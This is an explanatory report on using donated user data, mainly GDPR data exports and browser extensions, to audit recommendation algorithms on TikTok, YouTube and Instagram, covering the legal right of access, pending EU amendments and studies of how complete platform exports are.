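# Data donation for auditing platform recommendation algorithms

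## What data donation is and why auditors use it

Data donation is a research method in which people who use an online platform obtain or record their own data and give it to researchers for a stated purpose. Social scientists have used it to study how people follow the news, message their friends and search for political information. Researchers also use it for algorithm audits, in which they infer how an algorithm behaves from its inputs and outputs, usually without access to its code. This report covers audits of recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the items a platform shows each user, as in TikTok's For You feed and on YouTube's homepage.

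The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, defines a recommender system broadly enough to include the ordering of search results. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, quote that definition and warn against speaking of "the" algorithm as if a platform had only one. On YouTube, the homepage, search page, autoplay and Shorts section are separate technical products that work together but are developed separately.

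### The feedback loop

A recommender system uses a person's past behaviour to select and rank items, and the person's reaction becomes part of the next input. TikTok (2023) lists the inputs to its For You feed as the user's interactions (likes, shares, follows, comments), information about each video such as its caption and sound, and device and account settings, which count for less. Watching a long video to the end is a stronger sign of interest than living in the same country as its creator. Users can supply such signals without pressing anything. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, point out that TikTok starts drawing inferences from how long new users watch particular videos, whereas other services first ask them whom they want to follow.

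Recommendation algorithms usually choose posts in two steps, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A fast, rough filter first cuts the available posts to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each candidate (to like it, comment on it or keep watching it). The system ranks the candidates by that prediction, with adjustments so that one poster does not fill the whole feed. The prediction is based mostly on how similar users responded to similar posts. Age and location help when someone has just joined, but the record of their behaviour soon matters more. A person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of the videos, leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

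*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop formally. Each account has fixed signals *S*, such as a declared age, and a history *H* of every item shown so far and the user's response to it. At step *t*, the recommender takes *S* and the history up to step *t* − 1 and returns a probability distribution over the available items. The user sees an item *Z* drawn from that distribution and responds with an action *B*. The pair (*Z*, *B*) is added to *H*, and step *t* + 1 begins. Because each item is drawn from a distribution, two identical accounts can receive different items at the first step, and that difference then feeds into every later recommendation.

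*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) notes that users' responses also become training data for later versions of the model. This adds a slower loop to the one above, because what a platform recommends this month affects what it later recommends to everyone.

### Why an outside audit is hard

An auditor can test a simple classifier by running a fixed set of cases, changing one detail and running them again, but this method doesn't work for a feed. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson (2025) writes that companies hide nearly everything about their feeds except the final output, and that appears only on one person's screen. The input is that person's entire history. Morosini and colleagues describe the full input space as every possible trajectory of attributes, behaviour and past exposure, which is more than any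 auditor could test.

Auditors also cannot rerun a feed with only one thing changed. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) describes an example. In July 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of its automated accounts had ended up in "rabbit holes" of similar TikTok videos, with one reaching a run of depressing content in under half an hour. Finnish researchers replicated the experiment that December and did not find the effect. Both results can be right, because the accounts had different histories and TikTok may have changed its system between the two experiments.

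Auditors still lack data when a platform publishes its code. X released the source code of its For You feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), but the repository does not contain the histories from which the program builds each person's feed. Official auditors can also lack evidence. The DSA requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines the resulting reports. TikTok's auditors at KPMG had to check whether users' chosen settings changed their recommendations. They reported that they could not establish this for the whole evaluation period because they lacked sufficient evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems.

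### What an outsider can observe

Researchers outside a platform have several sources of evidence. Those in the table include research APIs (application programming interfaces), which let a researcher's software request data directly from a platform.

| Source | What it observes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | What users remember and think about their feeds | Most individual items; people recall their own online behaviour poorly |
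| Scraping and research interfaces | Public posts, often with counts of views and likes | Which users received which posts, and anything private |
| Sock puppets (accounts run by researchers, usually automated) | The feed that follows from behaviour the researchers control | The long histories and varied habits of real users |
| Donated exports | Real users' past activity, as the platform logged it | Whatever the platform leaves out of the file |
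| Live capture | The feed as it appears on a real user's screen | Everything before recording began, and devices on which the tool does not run |
| Experiments run with the platform | The difference a change to the algorithm makes to randomly assigned users | Questions the company does not want to test |

The method in the last row gives the strongest evidence about cause. In 2021 Twitter published a randomised experiment on several million users and found that its timeline algorithm favoured content from right-wing parties in six of the seven countries AlgorithmWatch lists; the exception was Germany. But Twitter itself chose to run and publish that study, and few companies have done the same.

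Research interfaces have the opposite weakness, in that they can supply many public posts without showing who saw them. The posts may also be incomplete. At a March 2026 workshop that the Open Data Institute helped convene, one researcher showed that data from a platform's DSA access route omitted information visible in its ordinary interface.

Donors can contribute evidence of exposure, meaning what the platform showed them, as distinct from what they chose to watch, like or share. They are real people whose accounts have real histories, but researchers give up control by relying on them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes the usual audit procedure, in which researchers define a user profile, script its actions and analyse the resulting recommendations. Donors follow no script, and each brings tastes and past exposures that researchers cannot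 fully observe. This makes it hard to separate the algorithm's contribution from the person's own.

### Two routes: the export and live capture

Donors can supply data in two ways. The first is a data export, a file the platform gives users who request their data, which users in Europe can demand under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Many papers call this file a data download package (DDP). The second is live capture, in which a browser extension, an app or screen recordings document the feed as it appears. An export contains past data, but only what the company logged and chose to include. Live capture starts only when the donor installs the tool, but it can record items the donor scrolled past without clicking.

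*Fulfilling data access obligations* (Hase, Ausloos and colleagues, 2024) uses "data donation study" for research with data exports, while other projects also use "donation" for browser extensions. Garimella encountered practical drawbacks with both methods while building tools for five platforms (*Data Donation on Social Media*, 2025). Google may take a few minutes to several days to prepare a YouTube export, and the donor then has to download a large archive and pass it on. Desktop browser extensions exclude the many people who use social media only on a phone.

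### One donor, from request to finding

*A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation* (Boeschoten, Ausloos and colleagues, 2020) describes the export route in five steps: recruit participants, have them request their files, process the files on the participants' own devices, ask for consent, and send the selected data to the researchers. Mara, an imagined donor, will serve as an example. Her case is based on a real TikTok study, *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023).

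Mara reads an invitation to a study and agrees to take part. She requests her data in the TikTok app's settings and waits a few days. The file lists the videos she watched and when she began each one, along with her likes, searches, comments and the accounts she follows. It also holds her private messages, her phone number and the IP addresses she logged in from. She opens the study's donation page, and a program running on her own device removes the messages, profile details and IP addresses. Because of this local processing, the researchers never receive the parts that the program removes. Mara looks over what remains, agrees to share it and uploads it.

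The researchers now have Mara's user trace, a time-ordered record of her activity. They can estimate how long she stayed with each video from the time between its start and the start of the next, then compare that with the video's length to judge whether she finished it. Her trace describes only her own activity. Zannettou and colleagues pooled the traces of 347 donors, which contained 9.2 million video views, or about 26,500 per donor. The donors did not finish 55% of the videos TikTok recommended. Their average daily viewing doubled over 80 days, but the share of videos they watched to the end stayed about the same. The team concluded that TikTok's algorithm probably gives more weight to time spent and likes than to whether people will finish a video.

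That interpretation goes beyond what the data show, since people may also watch more because they have come to like the app. Franziska Roesner, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington that the donations were not complete enough to answer all the team's questions. Boeschoten and colleagues divide such problems into errors of measurement, where the data fail to capture what the researcher wants to know, and errors of representation, where donors differ from the population of interest. Mara could have dropped out at the invitation, during the wait or at the upload, and people who drop out may differ from those who stay.

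### Origins

Zannettou and colleagues note that data donation was already a prominent movement in medicine before researchers took it up for digital platforms. In an early use of data donation to study an algorithm, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and its partners examined whether Google showed different voters different results before Germany's federal election in September 2017. For the project, called #Datenspende ("data donation"), they asked volunteers to install a browser extension that searched Google for the names of 16 parties and politicians every four hours and sent back the results.

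The extension ran the same searches from every volunteer's browser instead of recording the volunteers' own searches, so the input stayed constant and only the person and place varied. A feed without search terms does not allow this much control. In *What did you see?*, Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018) counted 4,384 installations and analysed results from more than 1,500 donors. An early Firefox version had given every user the same identification number, and the team had to discard about a third of the donated links from ordinary Google searches. The extension also disturbed what it measured, visibly raising the number of searches for some of the less famous politicians in Google's public statistics.

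At the Internet Governance Forum's *Data Donation* (2017) session in Geneva, AlgorithmWatch's founders reported that in Google searches for a politician's name, about eight of nine ordinary results were the same for everyone. Results for party names varied more, largely because of links to local branches. These figures gave little support to the fear that Google was showing voters very different results, at least for these searches. However, the volunteers were self-selected, and the organisers had chosen not to collect personal details, so they did not know the volunteers' ages or how many were women. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, one of the founders, called the method "only a partial audit" because it could not reconstruct how the algorithm worked.

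The export route opened up in May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply. Hase and colleagues identified twelve projects that collected exports between 2018 and 2024 from Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Netflix and other services. Over the same years, the older routes became more restricted. Boeschoten and colleagues wrote in 2020 that technology companies had cut off data from APIs and scraping. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to follow public posts, in 2024.

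These closures raised the demand for donated data, though donation replaces only part of what researchers lost. CrowdTangle and the Twitter API mainly provided public posts, which a few hundred donors cannot supply at close to the same scale. Boutopoulou therefore treats scraping, donation and an independent data intermediary as complements that solve different problems. One advantage of donated exports is that European law obliges companies to give users a copy of their own data, whereas a company can withdraw a research API when it likes.

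## The legal right to obtain one's own platform data

Mara can request her TikTok file because the GDPR gives people a right to see the data organisations hold about them. In the regulation's terms, Mara is the data subject and TikTok is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use her data. The same right appears in Article 8(2) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter ranks above ordinary legislation, so lawmakers can limit the right but must leave its essence intact.

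Academics had mostly encountered the GDPR as an obstacle, since it restricts how much personal data they may collect and how long they may keep it. In *Researching with Data Rights*, Ausloos and Veale (2020) proposed using it to obtain data. They group access requests with scraping as ways to get data through a platform's users without depending on the company's goodwill. In *Data subject rights as a research methodology*, Habu and Henderson (2023) reviewed 32 studies that had used data subject rights to collect data, most of which relied on the right of access.

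### What a donor can ask for

Article 15(1) entitles Mara to learn whether TikTok processes her personal data and, if so, to access it, along with certain facts about its use. These include the purposes, the recipients, how long TikTok expects to keep the data and the source of anything it did not collect from her. TikTok must also tell her about automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved". An auditor would want this information, but the duty to provide it is certain only for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Choosing the next video probably has no such effect, so Mara can't count on an explanation of her feed.

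Article 15(3) matters more for data donation, because it obliges the controller to provide a copy of the personal data it is processing. Ausloos and Veale point out that processing includes mere storage, so a company cannot leave out data just because it is not using it. They also note that personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, which often includes a company's opinions and guesses about someone, even mistaken ones. Mara's right therefore extends beyond the videos she watched and liked, and should include any interests TikTok has inferred for her and any stored record of what it showed to her account.

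However, the right covers only what the company has kept. If TikTok had no record of the videos Mara scrolled past, she could not make the company reconstruct one. Courts have also held that Article 15 generally entitles people to their data, not to whole documents. A technical description of the ranking model contains nothing about Mara, so the right does not cover it.

Under Article 15(4), the copy must not harm the rights and freedoms of others. Ausloos and Veale expect companies to use this provision mostly to protect third parties, such as people who exchanged messages with the donor. Companies may also invoke trade secrets. For example, a platform could argue that disclosing the score its model gave each video would help a competitor copy the model. According to the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its binding articles, such concerns should not lead a company to withhold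 everything.

### Deadlines, fees and grounds for refusal

Article 12(3) of the GDPR requires a company to answer a user's data request without undue delay and within one month. The company can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must tell the user within the first month and give its reasons. Automated download tools are usually much faster, but a researcher who needs data the tool leaves out should allow three months.

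Under Article 12(5), people can exercise these rights for free. The controller may charge a reasonable fee or refuse only if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", for instance because the person keeps repeating it, and the controller must prove that it is. The work needed to answer a request is not part of this test. Some companies have claimed an exemption for "disproportionate effort", which existed in some national laws before 2018, but Ausloos and Veale find no such exemption in the GDPR. They also cite guidance on portability from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. The board expects that companies specialising in automated data processing, such as large social media firms, will very rarely be able to justify a refusal.

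One export per donor is well within the GDPR's limits on access requests. A study that asked the same people for a new file every week would come closer to those limits, because Article 12(5) gives repetition as its example of what makes requests excessive, and Article 15(3) lets platforms charge a fee for further copies.

### Portability under Article 20

Article 20 gives users a related right to receive their data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format and to pass it to another controller. They can have the company send it directly where technically feasible. A university that decides how to use donated data is a controller, so a donation study closely resembles the transfer Article 20 describes.

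When someone requests their data electronically under Article 15 of the GDPR, the company only has to answer in a "commonly used electronic form". A PDF could meet that description, although a program may struggle to extract a table from it. Ausloos and Veale argue that the GDPR's principle of fairness obliges online services to send machine-readable answers to these requests, because they already hold the data in that form. This reading is reasonable, but Article 15 does not state such a rule.

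Article 20 covers less data, though. It applies only to data the user has "provided", which the EDPB interprets to include activity the company observed, such as searches and browsing. A watch history therefore qualifies, but the interests a company infers from it do not. The company must also be processing the data either with the user's consent or because it needs the data to perform a contract with them. Article 20 does not cover data processed on the basis of the company's "legitimate interests", a legal ground that permits some processing without consent.

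The word "provided" in Article 20 complicates audits of recommender systems. A video that Mara searched for and watched is plainly part of her activity, but one that TikTok placed in her feed and she ignored is arguably the company's activity, even though TikTok logged it under her account. Requests for evidence of exposure therefore have a stronger basis in Article 15. A donor who needs both wide coverage and a usable format can cite both articles in one request.

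Neither article prescribes a common file layout. The European Commission's 2012 draft of the GDPR would have let the Commission set a standard format for access requests in each sector, but that provision was dropped during the negotiations. As a result, researchers have to write separate software for each platform and fix it when the platform rearranges its files.

### A right that only the user holds

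Articles 15 and 20 of the GDPR give researchers no right to anyone's data but their own. A university can't use them to demand the histories of a thousand users from TikTok, however important its study is. The same rule protects users' privacy, since their files can contain messages and phone numbers.

A donation study therefore depends on many people making individual requests. Ausloos and Veale suggest that researchers first settle the study's aim, then identify the data it requires, and then find the GDPR provision that could be used to obtain that data, all before choosing a sample and recruiting participants. They also recommend that researchers file requests themselves beforehand and write a script to guide participants through the exchange with the company. Companies often comply in full only after participants contact them repeatedly. If a company refuses, the donor can complain to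 a data protection authority or go to court. Researchers can draft the letters, but they have no claim of their own under these articles.

Donors also choose when to request their data, and each person's record ends around the day of the request. A team comparing feeds during the same weeks therefore has to coordinate the requests or trim every record to a shared period.

People can use an individual right collectively. In Germany, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation ran the OpenSCHUFA campaign to reverse-engineer the country's main credit-scoring system. Over 4,000 people used its donation platform to share the records they had obtained from SCHUFA, the scoring company. Ausloos and Veale consider the campaign a logistical success that put pressure on the company. But its sample was biased because the donors were self-selected.

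### Whether the reason for a request matters

Recital 63 of the GDPR describes the right of access as a way for people to know about the processing of their data and check that it is lawful. If a person requests their data because a study invited them to, a company might refuse by arguing that helping with someone else's research is a different purpose.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the argument in *FT v DW* (2023) that a person can be refused a free first copy of their data because their purpose has nothing to do with data protection. A patient in Germany suspected that a dentist had made mistakes in his treatment, and he asked her for a free first copy of his records so that he could pursue a claim against her. She would supply it only if he paid the costs, as German law allowed. The German Federal Court of Justice referred the question to the CJEU.

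The CJEU held that the controller had to give the patient a free copy of his data and could not demand reasons for the request, because Articles 12(5) and 15 of the GDPR do not require any. Recital 63 could not add such a condition, since recitals are not binding and cannot override the articles. The court also reasoned that providing free copies without requiring a justification serves the legislation's aim of making the right easier to use. It said the patient was entitled to a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all his data, and warned that a summary could omit or misstate something relevant. Its remarks on summaries concerned medical records, but a donor whose platform sends monthly totals instead of a viewing log could make a similar argument.

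Countries had differed on whether a requester's motive mattered. Ausloos and Veale wrote in 2020 that English and Dutch courts clearly agreed that it was irrelevant. In Germany, companies could turn down requests that evidently served some other purpose, according to the employers' confederation BDA in its *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026).

The CJEU set a limit on the right of access in Brillen Rottler on 19 March 2026, summarised in its press release *A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered abusive* (2026). A man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and requested his data thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing published reports that he regularly subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. The man demanded at least €1,000 in compensation.

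The CJEU held that a company can refuse even a first request as excessive if it shows that the person made it to artificially create the conditions for compensation, rather than to learn about the processing and check its lawfulness. A court can consider whether the person had to provide the data, why they did so, how soon they made the request and how they behaved. It can also consider a public record of the person making many requests followed by claims. The CJEU left the German judge to apply this test to the man's case. It confirmed that people can receive compensation for a breach of the right of access if they prove actual damage and their own conduct was not its main cause.

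datenschutz notizen, in *When access requests become abusive*, calls the threshold strict and expects companies to find it hard to meet. An ordinary donor is a long way from it. She has used the platform for years for her own reasons and is not seeking compensation from it. Researchers may pay her for taking part, but that money doesn't come from the platform and doesn't depend on the platform breaking the law. A project that had people open new accounts solely in order to request data from them would look slightly more like the Brillen Rottler pattern, though it would still lack the claim for compensation.

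### The Digital Omnibus

A proposed change to the GDPR could undo much of this protection. In November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. One amendment to Article 12(5) would let a controller treat an access request as excessive when the person abuses GDPR rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data".

Mahieu (2025), in Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus*, finds two possible meanings in this wording. It could confirm the existing rule that companies may refuse abusive requests, in which case Mara would lose nothing. Or it could make any request for a purpose other than data protection abusive, which would let TikTok refuse hers because it was for a study.

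Even under the stricter meaning, some audits might qualify. Ausloos and Veale argue that data protection law arose to oversee the large databases on which society depends, and that research into how companies use personal data serves this aim especially well. A study of how TikTok turns viewing histories into recommendations fits that description, more so than a study that uses the same files to learn how people follow the news. But researchers would have to win this argument with each company, or in court, before getting any data.

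A new recital in the package would also let controllers treat "overly broad and undifferentiated" requests as excessive. Mahieu objects that people who don't know what a company holds can't specify what they want. At present, he notes, a company may ask someone to narrow a request, but the person can decline and insist on getting all their data. This matters for donation because the standard download may not contain all of a user's personal data. Facebook once told the privacy campaigner Max Schrems that its download tool gave him everything relevant and that his request for the rest was excessive. Austria's Supreme Court rejected the argument.

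Mahieu also argues that the rule would produce lawsuits without filtering out much abuse, because a company cannot know why someone is asking and people could state that their purpose was data protection. He considers the rule directly contrary to the CJEU's ruling on medical records, although the Commission presented it as a clarification. He also finds that parts of the text closely follow submissions from three trade associations. One of them, representing German property companies, had complained that tenants used access requests to pursue rent reductions.

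The digital rights network EDRi, in *Beyond Simplification*, warns that the proposal could let companies refuse, delay or charge for access requests by arguing that they are not exclusively about data protection. EDRi expects this to weaken individual and collective oversight, including efforts to uncover discrimination and profiling. Schrems's organisation noyb traced the proposal to a German debate about employees who use access requests in disputes with their employers, for example to prove unpaid overtime. Its statement, which Aggregatet republished, accuses the German government of calling this "abuse" and pressing in Brussels for limits.

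The German employers' association BDA complains that the CJEU's rulings stopped companies from rejecting access requests clearly made for purposes other than data protection. It says the resulting uncertainty has made requests harder to handle lawfully and created more organisational work, and it wants the new recital to define more precisely when a request is excessive. The Commission presents the whole package as a way to reduce administrative costs and estimates savings of up to €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers all the amendments, so it does not show how much the change to access requests would save.

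The argument from abuse has weakened since the Commission made its proposal, because Brillen Rottler now lets companies refuse requests from people who manufacture compensation claims. The amendment could also let them refuse people who want their data for a genuine purpose, such as a lawsuit or a study. Employers understandably don't want to supply evidence against themselves, but the people who most need an access request are often in a dispute with the organisation that holds the records.

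*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined how four past workplace cases might have gone under the amended rules. In one, six Uber drivers had used their access rights to find out how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, and Ola in a similar case, to disclose personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. They conclude that drivers would find it harder to get that result under the Omnibus, since a company could object that they were collecting evidence for an employment dispute. The analysis is hypothetical and the institute is not a neutral party, but the cases are real and closely resemble an algorithm audit.

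The amendment's immediate effect on data donation would depend on how donors get their files. Donors do not have to give a reason to use a download tool, and companies may keep offering such tools whatever happens to Article 12(5). The amendment would matter most to donors who request data that the tool omits, such as records of videos shown but not played. It would also make the tool less dependable, because a company that removed useful fields from its exports would have a new ground for refusing requests for them.

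### Where the negotiations stand

The amendment is not yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament must each adopt a position and then agree on a common text. Early in 2026, a compromise draft in the Council dropped several of the Commission's other changes, including a new definition of personal data (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). That definition could also have affected donors, because the right of access covers only data that is personal under the GDPR. If a company could treat viewing logs under a coded identifier as non-personal, it might not have to hand them over.

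The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"; Rudl, 2026) reports that the position leaves the definition of personal data formally unchanged but adds rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany said it objected to the cookie rules and the lack of a prior impact assessment, so its vote is not evidence that it opposes limits on access requests.

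Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, and Rudl expects it to settle its position in February 2027. Final negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin after that. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and a related privacy law. The campaign group noyb graded them by whether they would strengthen or weaken privacy in its *Data Privacy Ranking* (2026), published on the site GDPR-OMNIBUS. By its count, the centre-right European People's Party, Parliament's largest group, proposed 248 changes that would weaken privacy and 24 that would strengthen it. The Greens proposed 8 that would weaken it and 25 that would strengthen it, and the liberal group Renew proposed 30 of each. These counts reflect a campaign group's judgements of the whole package, so they suggest where resistance to the Commission might come from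 but don't show how Parliament will vote on Article 12(5).

### Other legal routes

Other laws let users or researchers obtain platform data without relying on Article 15. In the EU, the main ones are the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest technology companies as "gatekeepers", and the DSA.

| Legal route | Who makes the request | What it can supply | Main limit for an audit |
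|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | The user | All personal data the company holds on that user | No guarantee of a machine-readable file |
| GDPR Article 20 | The user | Data the user provided, including observed activity | Excludes inferences and data processed on some legal grounds |
| DMA Article 6(9) | The user, or a third party the user authorises | Data the user provided or generated, continuously | Applies only to services the Commission has designated |
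| DSA Article 40(4) | A vetted researcher, through a national regulator | Internal data, potentially on large numbers of users | Only for research on systemic risks in the EU |
| DSA Article 40(12) | A qualifying researcher | Publicly accessible data | Does not show which users saw a post |
| UK GDPR | The user | Much the same as GDPR Articles 15 and 20 | The company need only make a reasonable and proportionate search |
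| California Consumer Privacy Act | A California resident | The specific personal information a business has collected, including inferences | Two requests in twelve months |

Article 6(9) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to give users, and third parties they authorise, free tools for moving the users' data, including continuous and real-time access to it. A donor could in principle authorise a research team once and let it receive new data for months, instead of downloading and uploading files. The duty covers data the user provided or generated through their activity. Unlike GDPR Article 20, it does not exclude data processed under legitimate interests.

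The Commission has designated TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook under the Digital Markets Act. It decided in 2024 not to designate X because it did not consider X an important enough gateway between businesses and consumers. The Act's wording also leaves open a problem that arises under Article 20 of the GDPR. Users generate a record when they watch a video, but a platform could deny that they generate one when it shows them an item that they skip.

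Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a separate right to request internal data from very large platforms. They apply to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European base. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or to minors, or to assess how platforms address those risks. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a request. The platform must answer, but it can ask for changes if it lacks the data or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

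This procedure has been open since 29 October 2025, when the Commission's rules for it took effect. The rules give examples of data that researchers can request, including individual users' exposure to content and the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations. A successful application could therefore give researchers exposure records for a large random sample of users, which is hard to get through donation because donors have to volunteer. But researchers need a regulator's approval and depend on the platform's account of what data it holds. They also have no contact with the users, whereas donors can answer survey questions and explain what they were looking for.

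Article 40(12) of the DSA gives researchers a simpler route to publicly accessible data, without vetting by a regulator. Platforms have resisted it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the DSA that included failing to give researchers access to public data. Even if platforms complied fully, this data would not show what individual users were shown.

Outside the EU, the closest equivalent is in the United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR's access and portability rights in its own law after Brexit. The English Court of Appeal had already held, in cases that Ausloos and Veale cite, that access does not generally depend on a proper motive, so British donors do not need *FT v DW* for that point. The Digital Omnibus would not apply to them. Under a provision added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company need only make a reasonable and proportionate search when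 it answers a request. The Act also allows ministers to create a scheme under which researchers could obtain information from online services to study online safety.

The United States has no general federal right of access, but the California Consumer Privacy Act lets state residents ask a business that meets certain size thresholds for the specific pieces of personal information it has collected about them. The business has 45 days to answer and can extend that by another 45. It must deliver electronic copies in a portable and, where feasible, readily usable format. The Act's definition of personal information includes inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that residents can request these even when the business generated them internally. Californian donors have a clearer claim to such inferences than European donors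 have under Article 20 of the GDPR.

Platforms often offer the same download tool to users in places without such laws. Donors there can take part in a study in much the same way, but they have no legal claim if the company removes the tool or leaves something out of the file.

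## What a data export contains and how accurate it is

TikTok, YouTube and Instagram each decide what to include in a user's data export, and those choices limit what a donation study can find out. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026) compared the three platforms' exports as they stood in December 2024. An audit depends mainly on the watch history, which lists the items the user viewed, and nearly every field in it differs between the platforms.

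| Watch history | TikTok | YouTube | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | About six months, but over a year for some users | The user's whole time on the platform | At most about two weeks |
| Link to the item | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time of viewing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Title | No | Yes | No |
| Author | No | Yes, with a link | Yes |
| Advertisement label | No | Yes | Yes, in a separate file |

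TikTok's viewing history is little more than a list of links with times, so researchers have to look up every video to learn what it was about. YouTube's is readable as it stands. Instagram's names the account behind each post but does not identify the post. Instagram's list of liked posts does include links, so the company could presumably add them for viewed posts too.

The TikTok and Instagram exports also include the user's likes and the interests the platform has inferred about them. The YouTube export includes neither, and a donor has to get likes from the wider Google export. Zannettou and colleagues found that TikTok's comment history gives the text and time of each comment but not the video it was posted on. All three exports omit the time a user spends on the platform each day, although the apps display it. They also omit the reasons a user saw particular advertisements, and none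 comes with a guide to its contents.

### What one entry leaves out

Two lines of Mara's TikTok watch history might look like this, with invented values and each link shortened to the video's number:

```
2026-03-02 21:14:05   video 7400000000000000011
2026-03-02 21:14:14   video 7400000000000000012
```

The file doesn't record viewing time or the reason for a recommendation. Researchers can only estimate viewing time from the nine-second gap. Hase and colleagues point out that exports also don't distinguish items the platform recommended from items the user reached some other way, such as through a friend's message. If Mara had found the first video in her For You feed and the second by searching, the two lines in the file would not show that difference.

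An auditor would also want to know which videos the platform offered that the user didn't click, and in what position. This matters less on TikTok, because one video fills the screen and the order of the entries roughly follows the order of the feed. YouTube's homepage shows many videos at once, so a YouTube export records what users click much better than what they are shown. If the homepage offers Mara twenty videos and she clicks on one about gardening, her history gains the same line whether the other nineteen were about gardening or politics.

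Hase and colleagues could not establish whether a platform marks an item as "seen" as soon as it appears on the screen or only after it has stayed there for some time. If TikTok required a minimum viewing time, the videos Mara skipped fastest would be missing from her history, and her feed would look better matched to her tastes than it was.

### Testing exports against a known record

Karnam and colleagues cite a survey in which 86% of researchers who had used data exports had concerns about their reliability (Valkenburg, van der Wal and colleagues, 2025, *It is time to ensure research access to platform data*). A survey of opinion can't measure how many entries are wrong, so Karnam and colleagues tested the exports directly.

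The researchers ran an automated account on each platform so that they knew exactly what it had watched. In each session, a program controlled the mouse, played 20 to 25 short videos for a random 15 to 60 seconds each, and liked some of them, while the researchers logged all traffic between the browser and the platform. They ran nearly thirty sessions per platform between October and December 2024, then requested the accounts' data exports and compared them with the log.

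The study defined completeness as the proportion of logged activities that also appear in the export, and correctness as how closely the entries match the log in date and content. It compared the two records using Jaccard similarity, the number of entries found in both divided by the number found in at least one. If the log has 25 views and the export has 24 of them and nothing else, the score is 24/25, or 96%. One spurious entry in the export would lower the score to 24/26, or 92%.

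Consistency means that entries in an account's earlier export still appear in a later one, and that different users receive data for similar periods. The bots could test only the first part, so the team also collected exports from ten people in each of eight countries: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the UK, Brazil, the United States and India. The Indian donors gave no TikTok data because India has banned the app.

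| Test | TikTok | YouTube | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of viewing records | 100% | 99.5% | All home-feed views, but no watched reels |
| Correctness of viewing records | 100% | 99.5% | 91% |
| Difference in timestamps | About 5 seconds | About 5 seconds | Up to a minute |
| Entries lost between exports | None | 12% of views, from the first export to the third | 6% of likes, from the third export to the fourth |
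| Length of donors' viewing histories | Clusters at about 180 and 455 days | No clusters | Clusters at about 6 and 13 days |

The most serious fault in Instagram's export is that it recorded the bot's likes on reels, the short videos that most resemble TikTok's, but not its views of them. Researchers using such a file would see only the reels a donor liked, which are a poor guide to what Instagram recommended. Part of Instagram's lower correctness score is less concerning, because some accounts had changed their usernames or disappeared by the time of the export.

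TikTok did best, but the test was easier than real use. The bot stayed on every video for at least 15 seconds, so TikTok's perfect score doesn't show whether it logs a video that someone swipes past immediately. Zannettou and colleagues found that when their donors didn't finish a video, they usually left before the halfway point, which in a short video can be only a few seconds in. The bot also used a desktop browser, whereas most people watch TikTok on a phone. A five-second difference in timestamps is harmless when counting views per day, but it could matter when estimating how long someone watched a ten-second clip.

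On YouTube, nearly 62% of the entries that disappeared from one export to the next were advertisements, and the rest were videos no longer on the platform. Two donors who had watched the same videos could therefore submit different histories if one requested their data later than the other.

### Histories of different lengths

Karnam and colleagues analysed the length of TikTok histories from only the 49 donors who had used the app for at least 450 days, to rule out short histories caused by new accounts. Some still received about 180 days of viewing history, and others about 455. The length varied among donors within Germany and within France, while donors in the United States and Brazil consistently received about 180 days. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) collected 100 donated TikTok files and reports a similar range of 170 to 450 days.

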